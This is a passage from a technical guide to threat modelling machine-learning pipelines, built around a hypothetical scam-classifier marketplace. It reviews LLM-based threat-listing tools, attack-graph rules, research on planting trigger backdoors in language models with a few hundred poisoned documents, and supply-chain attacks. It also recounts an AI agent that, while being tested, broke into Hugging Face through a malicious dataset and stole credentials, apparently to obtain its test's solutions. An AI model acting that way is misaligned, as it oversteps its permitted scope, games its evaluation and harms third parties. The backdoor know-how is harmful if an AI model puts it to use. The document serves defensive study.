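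Two of their scores measure how well the lists match. Recall is the share of PILLAR's flow-and-category pairs that PriMod4AI also found. Overlap is the number of categories both tools list for a flow, divided by the number at least one lists, averaged over the flows. The last row of the table, calculated from their results, is for an imaginary tool that marks every category on every flow.

| List | Recall, face system | Overlap, face system | Recall, driving system | Overlap, driving system |
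|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriMod4AI, higher-scoring model | 85.0% | 0.642 | 85.2% | 0.726 |
| PriMod4AI, lower-scoring model | 77.5% | 0.617 | 80.2% | 0.686 |
| Every category on every flow | 100% | 0.71 | 100% | about 0.82 |

The imaginary tool does better on both measures without reading anything. PILLAR's pruned list still covers most of the possible pairs, so almost any long list will resemble it. These scores therefore give no evidence that PriMod4AI can tell which threats apply to which flow. (It isn't even clear which model did better on the face system. The summary gives the higher scores to GPT-OSS, but the flow-by-flow results give them to Llama.)

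Much of the disagreement on the face system comes from one category, unawareness. PILLAR's pruned list never includes it, while one PriMod4AI model flagged it on six flows and the other on all eight. It could be a false threat or a real one that the analyst should have kept. Only a threat list written by independent experts could settle which it is.

Savaliya and colleagues had no reference for attacks on models, so they compared the two language models' threats with each other. They first merged threat names that shared more than a fifth of their words. This test is very loose, because "model inversion attack" and "model extraction attack" share two of four distinct words and would count as the same threat, though one reconstructs training data and the other copies the model. After merging, the models agreed on 78% of the threats for the face system and 71.5% for the driving system.

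The paper also reports Cohen's kappa values of 0.75 and 0.69. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance: κ = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e), where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. But for a single set of yes-or-no judgements, kappa can be at most about 0.58 with 78% agreement and about 0.47 with 71.5%. The reported values might be averages over flows, but the paper doesn't say so. The plain percentages are safer to use, though they measure only agreement, and two models that learned from similar texts can make the same mistake.

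### Reading the diagram as a picture

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) starts with an image of the architecture diagram instead of structured records. It is designed for AI agents, programs in which a language model decides which tools to use. It adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks specific to agents, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads.

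ASTRIDE fine-tunes three vision-language models, which take both images and text, on example diagrams so that they can identify threats. It has no retrieval step. Each model analyzes a new diagram separately and lists the threats and affected components. A language model then compares the three lists, resolves conflicts and writes a final list with a category, component, description and countermeasure for each threat.

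Bandara and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 1,200 automatically generated records. They set aside about 200 of these for testing but report no accuracy score on them. Instead they show the training curves and a few examples. The error on validation data was up to three times the error on training data, which they acknowledge as a sign of overfitting. In one example, a model found only prompt injection before fine-tuning, but afterwards it also found poisoned context in the agent's reasoning component and unsafe use of tools.

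This shows that fine-tuning taught the model to give longer answers in the desired vocabulary. It is unknown whether the additional threats were correct or how many others the model missed. Bandara and colleagues mention agreement with expert-annotated data, but they name no experts and describe the dataset as automatically generated. They also claim significantly better accuracy but give no figure for it.

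The marketplace would have little use for ASTRIDE because the marketplace's classifier isn't an agent. It could use PriMod4AI to identify privacy threats to its messages, but PriMod4AI examines one data flow at a time. It could miss an attack that begins with a stolen password and ends with a different model on the server, because the attack involves several flows and none of them looks alarming by itself.

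### Deriving attack paths from facts and rules

An attack graph shows how an attacker could combine several steps. MulVAL, a widely used open-source tool, builds such graphs from facts and rules. A fact might be that a server accepts connections from the internet. A rule has the form "if A and B, the attacker gains C". The tool applies the rules to the facts, adds each conclusion as a new fact, and repeats until it finds nothing new. A rule applies only when all its conditions hold, but if several rules can produce the same conclusion, any one of them is enough.

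*A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (2022) lists the four inputs MulVAL needs: known vulnerabilities, the state of the system, its security policy and the rules. The original rules are about computer networks. They treat a training set like any other file, so MulVAL cannot infer from them that someone who changes the training set can alter the decisions of a model on a different machine.

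*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) fills this gap by adding rules for attacks on models and facts about models, training data, data-processing jobs, monitoring and retraining. The rule for fooling a model through repeated queries, for example, requires a vulnerable model and an attacker who can query it and knows its task. The poisoning rule has more conditions, including write access to the training data and labels, and a model that the company retrains continuously.

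They demonstrated the extension on a small system of their own design and limited it to two attack techniques. The extension found two paths. In the first, the attacker reaches the prediction service from the internet and fools the model through queries. In the second, the attacker breaks into the web server, moves to the database of prepared training data, tampers with the data through a second vulnerability, and waits for the hourly retraining. The main attraction of this method for a pipeline is that it shows ordinary break-ins and poisoning on the same path.

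Bitton and colleagues also calculate a risk for each path by multiplying the probabilities of its steps by the impact. The query path gets about 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.2 and the poisoning path gets 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 = 0.1, so they recommend dealing with the query path first. The 0.35 is for an attack with low performance, but their printed formula assigns such attacks 0.71. With that value, both paths score about 0.2 and neither takes priority. The formula is probably a copying error, since an attack that works badly should have the lower probability, but the ranking isn't very robust if it depends on this one value.

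Finding two paths in a system designed to contain them shows that the rules work as intended. Bitton and colleagues did not compare the graph with a list from independent analysts or with real incidents, so they give no estimate of what it would miss.

### Three rules for the marketplace

Suppose that a data scientist at the marketplace once needed to release a model in a hurry, and an administrator gave the development account permission to write to the private registry. Nobody removed the permission. An attacker has now stolen the account's credential. The analyst enters five facts:

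```
holds(attacker, devCredential).
grantsWrite(devCredential, registry).
storedIn(scamModel, registry).
serves(api, scamModel).
noSignatureCheck(api).
```

The last two mean that the API server runs whatever file the registry holds as the scam model, and that it doesn't check a signature first. Three rules then describe what an attacker can do. In each rule, the conclusion is on the left of ":-" and the conditions are on the right. Capital letters stand for any person (P), credential (C), registry (R), model (M) or server (S).

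```
canWrite(P, R)        :- holds(P, C), grantsWrite(C, R).
canReplace(P, M)      :- canWrite(P, R), storedIn(M, R).
controlsAnswers(P, S) :- canReplace(P, M), serves(S, M),
                         noSignatureCheck(S).
```

The program goes through them like this:

1. The attacker holds the development credential, and the credential grants write access to the registry. Therefore the attacker can write to the registry.
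2. The attacker can write to the registry, and the registry stores the scam model. Therefore the attacker can replace the scam model.
3. The attacker can replace the scam model, and the API server serves it without checking a signature. Therefore the attacker controls the API's answers.

Each conclusion supplies a condition for the next rule, so removing any one of the five facts breaks the path. Two of them have to stay because the company needs to store the model somewhere and serve it. The company can still break the path in development by making stolen credentials expire quickly, in the registry by withdrawing the write permission, or in deployment by checking signatures at the server. The choice depends on what each control costs.

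Another route may make one of these controls useless. If the development account can also edit build jobs, and those jobs run with the build service's permissions, the attacker can make the build service write to the registry. Once the analyst adds a rule for this, `canWrite` has two possible causes, and withdrawing the direct permission no longer breaks the path. A program that has the facts will find such routes, which people easily miss in a large system.

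The signature check can fail too. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli, 2025) extends MulVAL to software supply chains. Under one of its rules, an attacker who controls a machine also has any private signing key on it. If the marketplace keeps its signing key on the machine where data scientists work, an intruder there could sign the replacement model. Under other rules, a compromised build environment produces malicious files, which compromise the machines that run them. The rules are for software in general, but the marketplace could use them for model files with few changes.

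*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) is a more direct successor to the work of Bitton and colleagues, and comes from the same university with two of the same authors. Gandhi and colleagues wrote MulVAL facts and rules for applications made of several AI agents and tested them on a trip planner and an automatic e-mail responder. In the trip planner, an attacker's instruction passes from one agent to the next until the finished itinerary sends the traveller to a dangerous place. They carried out the attacks on working test applications, which is better evidence than a diagram alone. But they wrote rules specifically for these scenarios, so it's unsurprising that the attack graphs contain them.

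The graph is also limited to attacks in the vulnerability database, unless someone enters others by hand. No standard database covered weaknesses in particular language models, so Gandhi and colleagues started one. It had 44 records at the time of writing, from three papers and their own experiments.

### Filling the inventory from files the company already has

Both methods need an accurate description of the pipeline, and writing one by hand takes much of the time that automation is supposed to save. But much of the information already exists in machine-readable files, such as an AI bill of materials, which lists the models, datasets and software packages in a system, with their versions and origins.

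| Source | What it would tell the marketplace | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline definition, the file that tells the build service which steps to run | The training job reads the dataset and the downloaded classifier, then writes to the private registry | Experiments that data scientists run by hand; labels that contractors send by e-mail |
| Cloud configuration | Which accounts can write to the registry; which servers accept connections from the internet | Passwords that colleagues share; permissions on outside services such as the public hub |
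| AI bill of materials | The name, version and origin of the classifier, the dataset and each package | Who can change them; anything the classifier's publisher didn't declare, such as its training data |

A program could translate the second row almost directly into facts like `grantsWrite(devCredential, registry)`, so it would find the forgotten permission that nobody mentioned in a workshop. The analyst can look up the names in the bill of materials in lists of known vulnerabilities. The bill contains no access rights, so the analyst can't derive an attack path from it unless the other two sources supply them.

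In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) recommend work in this direction. Researchers can already extract data flow diagrams from the source code of some applications. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest extending this to dependency lists, software bills of materials and container definitions (the files that specify what goes into a packaged program), but they haven't tested the idea.

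Gaps in the inventory affect the two methods differently. A logic program treats a missing fact as false. If the cloud export omits the registry permission, the first rule fails and the whole path disappears from the report, which makes the pipeline look safer than it is. A spelling difference can have the same effect. In the facts that Gandhi and colleagues print for the trip planner, one agent is `travelResearch` in some lines and `travelRsrch` in others. They probably shortened the name to fit the page, since their graph does include the step. But if someone entered the facts as printed, the program would treat the two names as different agents and never complete the attack.

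The analyst can reduce this danger by having the program assume that an attack succeeds unless the inventory lists a working check. The third rule above instead requires a fact that the server makes no signature check, so a server nobody has examined counts as safe. Assuming that attacks succeed produces some false threats, but these prompt someone to find out whether a check exists.

A language model may fill a gap in a system's description with a guess. *From Incomplete Architecture to Quantified Risk* (Huang, Poskitt and Shar, 2026) deliberately uses this ability for industrial systems, whose documentation is often old or missing. Its example is FrostyGoop, malware that left more than 600 apartment buildings in Ukraine without heating for two days. The public reports on the attack omit the firewall rules and the exact location of the remote access gateways. The paper's tool builds a description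 of the architecture from what is available, though the current prototype reads only images, with some context from the user. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the description and the later risk estimates depends on the documents people supply.

If the model makes a plausible but wrong guess about a firewall, the threat list can include an attack path that doesn't exist or miss a real one. The marketplace should therefore have the model mark every fact as inferred or as found in a named file, and have someone confirm the inferred facts before the program uses them.

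### What three methods missed at a small company

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also tested threat modelling for generative AI in practice by applying three published methods to a business-intelligence system at a small company. The system reads customers' e-mails and writes market reports for them, using language models for some of the processing. Two of the methods were manual, while the third, ThreatFinderAI, came with a tool that partly automates the search for threats using attack graphs and public catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS.

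The researchers checked the results against OWASP's list of ten risks for applications built on large language models, nine of which applied to the system. All three methods found disclosure of sensitive information, poisoning, and excessive use of resources. ThreatFinderAI and one of the two manual methods also found prompt injection. None of the methods found supply-chain vulnerabilities, improper handling of the model's output, excessive agency (giving a model too much power to act), leakage of the system's instructions, or misinformation.

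The tool therefore covered the same four categories as one of the manual methods. It saved effort but didn't find more kinds of threats, presumably because it can only find threats that its catalogue and diagram cover. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues point out that none of the three methods had symbols for third-party machine learning packages or container images. An analyst who can't draw a component is unlikely to list threats to it, so the marketplace's analyst would probably miss threats to the classifier it downloads from a stranger.

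The study somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the researchers examined only the processes that use language models and the flows in and out of them. Many supply-chain threats arise earlier, when a developer chooses a package or a model. OWASP's categories are also general, so an empty row doesn't prove that this company had a vulnerability of that kind. But the supply chain is too important to a machine learning pipeline to leave off the threat list, and the marketplace should add it by hand if its tool doesn't.

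Seven members of the company's development team read a report on the results and rated the methods. They hadn't used the methods themselves, so these are first impressions. They gave ThreatFinderAI the highest scores on all seven questions, including effort and the ability to find threats specific to generative AI. They valued the warnings about prompt injection, poisoning and data leaks most, and one wrote that the team wouldn't have caught the leaks through cloud APIs on its own. They also wanted templates, a short training session and a connection to the ticketing system they already use. The ticketing connection is a sensible request, since threats that aren't assigned to anyone will probably stay unfixed.

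### Completeness, repeatability and false threats

Nobody has measured how many threats either method misses. Doing so would require a pipeline whose threats independent experts had already listed, and even that list might be incomplete. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which people using STRIDE tended to overlook threats. Language models and attack graphs probably miss different threats. A language model can suggest something for which nobody has written a rule, such as a contractor who takes bribes to mislabel scams. An attack graph will include that threat only if an analyst has thought of it, but the graph can combine known steps into paths that nobody has described.

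Attack graphs are clearly more repeatable than threat lists written by language models. The same facts and rules always give the same graph, so a new path means that something in the pipeline or the rules has changed. Savaliya and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes a model choose its words partly at random, and they didn't measure how much the threats varied between runs of the same model. A company that compares this month's list with last month's could mistake that variation for a change in its security. Lowering the temperature would make the answers more consistent but no more correct.

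PILLAR's results give a rough idea of how many false threats a language model produces. For the face system, PILLAR suggested threats in all 56 combinations of flow and category, and the analyst kept 40 and judged the other 29% irrelevant. For the driving system, the share judged irrelevant was about 18%. These figures come from an older tool designed to go through every category, and PriMod4AI prompts its model to be more selective. Even so, a company should plan for someone to read the whole list.

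Attack graphs produce false threats when a rule is too broad. Soeiro and colleagues, for example, treat every file that depends on a stolen signing key as malicious. Their rule contains no dates, so it also flags files signed years before the theft. This is a reasonable precaution during an incident but a nuisance in a routine report. The error is easy to trace because the graph shows which facts and rules led to each conclusion, and an analyst can correct the rule once for all later runs. A language model also gives reasons, but correcting one of them doesn't ensure that the next answer will be better.

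Writing the rules is the most laborious part of building attack graphs. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) describes adapting MulVAL to a new field as substantial engineering work. Language models may help write the rules. *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) proposes extracting the conditions and results of attack steps from written reports and turning them into rules. *Automating Attack Graph Construction* also starts with rules written by a language model and uses MulVAL for the reasoning, but it leaves measuring the accuracy of such rules to later work.

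This division of labour would suit the marketplace. A language model could propose threats and draft rules, a person could check them, and the logic program could rerun the approved rules whenever the cloud configuration changes. The checking is manageable because rules, unlike a list of threats, don't have to be rewritten whenever the pipeline changes. The marketplace could start with a few outcomes it most wants to prevent, such as a stranger controlling the API's answers or reading private messages, and write only the rules that describe how those outcomes could happen.

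## Training data: poisoned documents and hostile dataset files

Data can harm a pipeline through what a model learns from it, or through what a data file does to the machine that opens it. Suppose the marketplace wants more examples and downloads a public collection of scam messages. Some messages could teach the classifier to let certain scams through. An attacker could also build the file to exploit a flaw in the import program and expose its passwords, even if the company never trains on the messages. An analyst who lists only "data poisoning" as a threat at the data stage will probably choose controls for the messages and overlook the file.

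### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Some data poisoning makes a model worse overall, as the moved labels did to the pedestrian detector, and an ordinary accuracy test will usually reveal it. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase chosen by the attacker.

Earlier studies of language models assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, for example 0.1%. Large models train on more text than small ones, so they would be harder to poison under this assumption. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that share.

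The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), using about 20 tokens, or pieces of words, per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, which made 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents. They ran each combination three times.

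Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Anthropic says the team chose gibberish because they could measure it during training, whereas many other backdoors show up reliably only after fine-tuning.

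Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. At a perplexity of 50, each token is as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed at every size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, and the increase with 250 exceeded 200 by the end of training. The last column below shows how many documents of the same average length (1,680 tokens) an attacker would need to control 0.1% of the training text.

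| Model | Training text | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

One person could write 250 web pages in a few weeks, or in an afternoon with a program. Publishing 155,000 pages and getting all of them into a training set would be a much larger project.

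The number of poisoned examples an attack needs isn't always 250. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data poisoned to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. When they varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5%, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. But the attack needed more of them when many were packed into the same training step. When every example in a step was poisoned, the attack took about four steps of 1,024 examples, or roughly 4,100 in all. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to be trained on poisoned examples in a certain number of separate steps.

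Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the marketplace's situation. They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the same switch to German with datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. For all three sizes, the attack worked on more than 80% of prompts once the dataset contained between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They then fitted a formula to the results:

S = (2/n)^(0.9^b)

S is the success rate, n is the number of examples in the dataset and b is the number of poisoned ones. Solving for b gives

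b = ln( ln(n/2) / ln(1/S) ) / ln(1/0.9)

Dataset size is inside two logarithms, so it has very little effect. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises b, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success, by only about 17%. Rounding in the printed constants barely changes that percentage, but the constants seem too heavily rounded to predict the count itself. They give 32 and 37 poisoned examples, fewer than the experiments needed. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

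The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, mattered far more than the size of the dataset. With 1,000 examples, the attack needed 20 poisoned ones to reach 80% success at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest.

### What the experiment leaves open

The largest model the team trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, and commercial models can be much larger. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the pattern continues as models grow. It is also unclear whether the pattern holds for more complicated behaviour, such as inserting flaws into code, which earlier researchers found harder to plant than gibberish. There is some evidence that it does. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than the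 amount of clean data.

Later training can weaken a backdoor. When the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards removed nearly all of their effect. In Pythia, the effect faded slowly as training continued on clean text. Fine-tuning the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, used to imitate safety training, also weakened the backdoor. A hundred of these examples cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and longer training on them brought it close to zero on Pythia.

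These results are encouraging, but German questions with English answers are a remedy for one particular backdoor, and a company that doesn't know what an attacker planted can't write the matching examples. Souly and colleagues also cite earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues that found backdoors survived safety training, especially in larger models. They say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack on a model that goes through realistic training after the poisoning.

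They also didn't have to get their documents into someone else's dataset. Anthropic thinks the difficulty of getting this access usually limits attackers more than the number of documents does. Attackers don't face that difficulty at the marketplace, which collects training messages from anyone who opens an account.

### Scoring a threat that more data doesn't dilute

Collecting more messages could lower the marketplace's risk only if the share of poison mattered. If the count matters, collecting more may raise the risk, because every new data source is another place to insert poison, while the attacker's effort stays about the same. In Manadhata and Wing's terms, the attack surface gains items and the effort for each item doesn't rise.

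If the marketplace trains on two million messages, 250 of them are 0.0125% of the dataset. A rule that no account may supply more than 0.1% of the data would still let one seller contribute 2,000 messages. The company should instead limit each account to a fixed number of messages, and count similar messages across accounts because a swindler can open several.

Spot checks also require a lot of reading. If a reviewer reads a random share s of the messages, the chance of missing all 250 poisoned ones is (1 − s)^250. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the reviewer must read about 1.2% of the dataset, or 24,000 messages. If the dataset doubles, so does the reading, but the attacker has no extra work.

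The reviewer must also recognise poisoned messages, which may look fine. A swindler could send a few hundred innocent messages that all contain the same odd greeting. The contractors would correctly label them "harmless", and the classifier might learn that the greeting means a message is harmless. The swindler could then put the greeting in his scams. This attack would probably take more examples than the experiments by Souly and colleagues, who chose the desired answers as well as the text, because the swindler controls only the text.

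The marketplace's classifier also differs from the models in the experiments, so the company should measure how many poisoned messages an attack on its own classifier would need. It could make four copies of the dataset, plant 50, 100, 250 or 500 messages with a made-up greeting in each, train a classifier on each copy, and see when scams with the greeting start to get through. This would take four training runs of a small model, and the analyst could then replace "medium" in the threat list with, for example, "about 250 messages from free accounts".

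### Controls on what the data teaches

Source records, filtering and tests of the trained model all help defend against poisoned data. A source record shows which account sent a message and when, who labelled it, and which versions of the dataset include it. A filter can use this record to look for rare phrases that come mostly from a few accounts or appear suddenly. The record is also useful after training. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the poison first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. A company that deletes its training data after each run loses much of this advantage.

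Souly and colleagues list five kinds of defence against backdoors, a classification they take from Hubinger and colleagues. The last column shows where the marketplace could use each one.

| Defence | What the defender does | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Input inspection | Looks for anomalies in the text, such as very improbable words | Data, deployment |
| Input synthesis | Tries to reconstruct possible triggers from the trained model | Development |
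| Input modification | Changes inputs slightly so that a trigger no longer works | Deployment |
| Model reconstruction | Fine-tunes on clean examples or removes suspicious parts of the model | Development |
| Model inspection | Compares the model with clean and backdoored ones | Development, registry |

Inspection raises false alarms because real messages are full of oddities, modification fails if the trigger survives the change, and fine-tuning on clean examples can be ineffective for large models. Filtering the data doesn't rule out a backdoor either. Souly and colleagues cite Bouaziz and colleagues, who in 2025 made a model learn responses to particular prompts even though those responses never appeared in the training text.

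Ordinary accuracy tests are almost useless for detecting backdoors. On eight standard benchmarks, the poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one. A test can find a backdoor only if it includes the trigger or something close to it, but in Pythia, triggers that only resembled the real one soon stopped working as clean training continued.

### The Hugging Face intrusion, from the platform's side

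Hugging Face's servers open and process the datasets that users upload. In July 2026, an AI agent used this to break into the platform while OpenAI was testing the agent's ability to exploit software. OpenAI revealed its models' involvement on 21 July, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face believes the agent was trying to steal the solutions to its test.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset abused two flaws in dataset processing, and describes both as ways of running code. Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to its summary, as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), only one flaw ran code. The other made the processing program return the contents of files on its own machine, including passwords and access tokens.

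The leak alone gave the agent credentials. A company that had read only the first account, without this correction, might forbid datasets to run code and consider the problem solved, leaving the leak open.

From the processing program, the agent gained control of the host machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. It also got into the internal network and the systems that hold Hugging Face's source code. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* emphasises the role of one overly broad credential, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes as a shared credential with full administrator rights.

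The damage to customers was small compared with this access. According to the summary Schneier quotes, the agent read five datasets that seem related to its test, along with records of search queries. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with public models or datasets, and it checked its published software packages and found them clean. The damage was limited partly because the agent had a narrow aim. Another attacker could have spent the same weekend trying to alter popular models.

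Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from noise in its security alerts, and several signals together revealed the intrusion. Staff then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions, which took hours instead of days. They first tried commercial models, but these refused to process the attack commands, so they ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own servers. They advise other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

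Afterwards, Hugging Face closed both flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and tightened its rules on what may run in its clusters. It also changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a person within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that alerts didn't reach anyone quickly enough during the weekend of the attack.

### Controls on the machine that opens the data

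A program that opens strangers' files should be set up on the assumption that an attacker will eventually control it. The security company Rapid7 recommends giving such programs as few permissions as possible, separating them from the rest of the network, and keeping broad cloud and cluster credentials away from them. This advice fits the incident well, because a processing job only needs to read one upload and write one result, and a credential limited to those actions would have been of little use to the agent.

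Limits on outbound connections also help, because the agent directed its attack through public internet services. But a list of trusted addresses isn't enough. Schneier quotes the platform's finding that output from the agent's commands left through Hugging Face's own API and through datasets the agent controlled. A processing job may need to contact its own company's API, so the company also has to restrict what the job can write there.

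Rapid7 suggests watching for processing jobs that unexpectedly access passwords, cloud settings or internal APIs. Elastic matches each step of the intrusion to detection rules it already offers. Their lists are a reasonable starting point for a team that doesn't monitor its data jobs, though both companies wrote after the event and have products to sell.

Such teams may be common. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* that dataset processing gets almost no security scrutiny because companies treat it as plumbing. He gives no figures, but the marketplace could easily fit his description. If its import job runs under the development account, an attacker could use a hostile scam collection to steal the `devCredential`, the starting point of the attack path to the registry. The import job should have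 its own account, without access to the registry or the private messages.

### Why neither set of controls covers the other

Isolating the import job does not keep out the poisoned messages with the odd greeting. They are ordinary text, so the job will copy them into the dataset without any error. The attack also involves no stolen password or unusual connection that a monitor could detect.

Filters for poisoned text don't stop a hostile file either. The attack may be in the file's settings instead of its messages, and it can succeed before the filter has read anything. The filter has to open the file, which means an attacker can exploit the filter too, so the marketplace should run its filters inside the isolated environment.

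Security professionals also confuse these two problems. In the same SC Media article, Rohit Valia, who runs Tumeryk, responds to the intrusion by recommending that organisations test open models for changes in behaviour. That is good advice against poisoning, but Hugging Face found no altered models, and a behaviour test would not have detected an agent stealing credentials.

An intruder who uses a hostile dataset file to take control of a processing job can also poison data that outsiders normally can't touch, if the job has permission to change datasets. Isolating the job and narrowing its credentials protect against this kind of poisoning.

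### Poison that passes every stage's checks

The swindler's greeting enters the marketplace's pipeline at the data stage and does no harm until deployment. The usual checks at each stage in between could work correctly and still fail to detect it.

| Stage | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Contractors read and label the messages | The labels are correct |
| Development | The build service tests accuracy on messages kept out of training | Accuracy is as good as before |
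| Registry | A scanner looks for malicious code, and the registry checks the signature | The file contains no malicious code and comes from the build service |
| Deployment | The API checks logins and limits requests | A logged-in user sends one message |

The registry's result is the most likely to mislead. A file scanner checks for code, but this kind of backdoor is made of numbers, like the rest of the model. A valid signature shows that nobody changed the file after the build service signed it, but it doesn't verify the data used to train the model.

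The attack graph for the marketplace would also omit this path, because its three rules begin with write access to the registry. Two more rules can add it. In them, D is any dataset and N is the number of examples a person contributed to it.

```
canPlantTrigger(P, M) :- contributes(P, D, N), N >= 20,
                         trainedOn(M, D).
canUseTrigger(P, S)   :- canPlantTrigger(P, M), serves(S, M),
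                         canQuery(P, S).
```

The threshold of 20 is the lowest count that was enough in the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, and it doesn't depend on the size of D. Nearly every active seller sends 20 messages in a year, so the program would report a path from nearly every seller to the API. Neither withdrawing the forgotten registry permission nor checking signatures at the server would break any of these paths. The warning is too broad to act on seller by seller, but it correctly shows that the company has to rely on filtering and model tests, since it can't stop sellers from sending messages.

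The operators will probably notice the harm first, when users complain about scams that all contain the same greeting. They can block the greeting at the API within minutes, but they can't remove it from the model. To remove it, someone has to find out which dataset version the model learned from, which messages in it contain the greeting, and which accounts sent them. If the company kept those records, the data team can delete the messages and retrain from the original downloaded classifier, then check whether any other model used the same data.

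## Development: compromised packages and stolen platform credentials

The marketplace's data scientists and build jobs run a lot of third-party code. A training script might import 30 packages, each of which installs others, and all of them run with the permissions of the account that started the script. That account can read the private messages and use any password in the job's settings. It can also write to the registry because nobody withdrew that permission. An attacker can get this access by tampering with a package or stealing the account's login.

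*Becoming the trainer* draws on attacks that Hawkins's team at IBM staged for clients to describe what an intruder finds at this stage. Notebooks can contain plain-text passwords for other services. The cloud machines that run training often keep credentials in environment variables, settings that programs running on the machine can read. A malicious package may therefore reach the data or the registry without a second break-in.

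### The Ultralytics releases of December 2024

Ultralytics is a Python package for training and running models that recognise objects in images. Its developers keep the source code on GitHub and publish releases on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository from which most Python users install packages. GitHub Actions automates the steps between the two. It runs workflows, which are files that list what to run when, for example, someone proposes a change or a new version is due.

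In December 2024, an attacker got code that mined cryptocurrency into four published versions. The attack had four steps:

1. **Untrusted input.** Anyone can propose a change to a public project by opening a pull request. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) classes the attack as a "pwn request", in which a pull request causes a workflow to run an outsider's commands with the project's own permissions.
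2. **Poisoned cache.** A build cache stores files from one run so that later runs can skip some work. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attacker targeted the cache that the project used when building releases.
3. **Malicious releases.** On 4 December, the project's real release workflow built version 8.3.41 with the poisoned cache and published it. It stayed online for about 12 hours. The maintainers released 8.3.42 as the fix, but they hadn't found the cause, and ReversingLabs reports that the fix contained the same malicious code. A clean version followed later that day.
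4. **Leftover token.** On 7 December, the attacker published 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 directly to PyPI, without the workflow. They used an API token, a long-lived password for programs, which the maintainers had not revoked. PyPI thinks the token may have dated from before the project changed to a safer way of publishing.

The attack crossed the boundary between builds that handle pull requests from strangers and builds that produce releases. Code review could not catch the malicious code because the attacker added it after review, and the source on GitHub stayed clean.

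Separating builds that handle outside proposals from release builds would have stopped the first two releases. A workflow that handles outside proposals should have no secrets and no way to write anything a release will use, and a release build should start from an empty directory. PyPI advises against shared caches in release builds and against `pull_request_target`, a GitHub trigger that can give a stranger's request the project's permissions. The marketplace has few outside contributors, but its build service should still not reuse cached files from data scientists' experiments when building a model for release.

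Users helped expose the attack. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) mentions a reported mismatch between the code on GitHub and the code on PyPI, and a user whose processor was running at 100%. Cryptocurrency mining is easy to notice because it uses a lot of computing power, but a program that copies passwords and then stops would probably have gone unnoticed for longer.

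### What the publication records could and couldn't do

Ultralytics had adopted Trusted Publishing, PyPI's alternative to long-lived tokens. With it, the build service proves to PyPI which workflow is running and receives a credential that soon expires. The workflow can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of where a file was built, and a public log keeps a copy.

These records made the investigation much easier. They showed that the first two malicious versions had come through the project's usual workflow, so the malicious code must have been in the source repository or added during the build. The last two versions had no attestation and no matching activity in the repository, which pointed to a stolen token.

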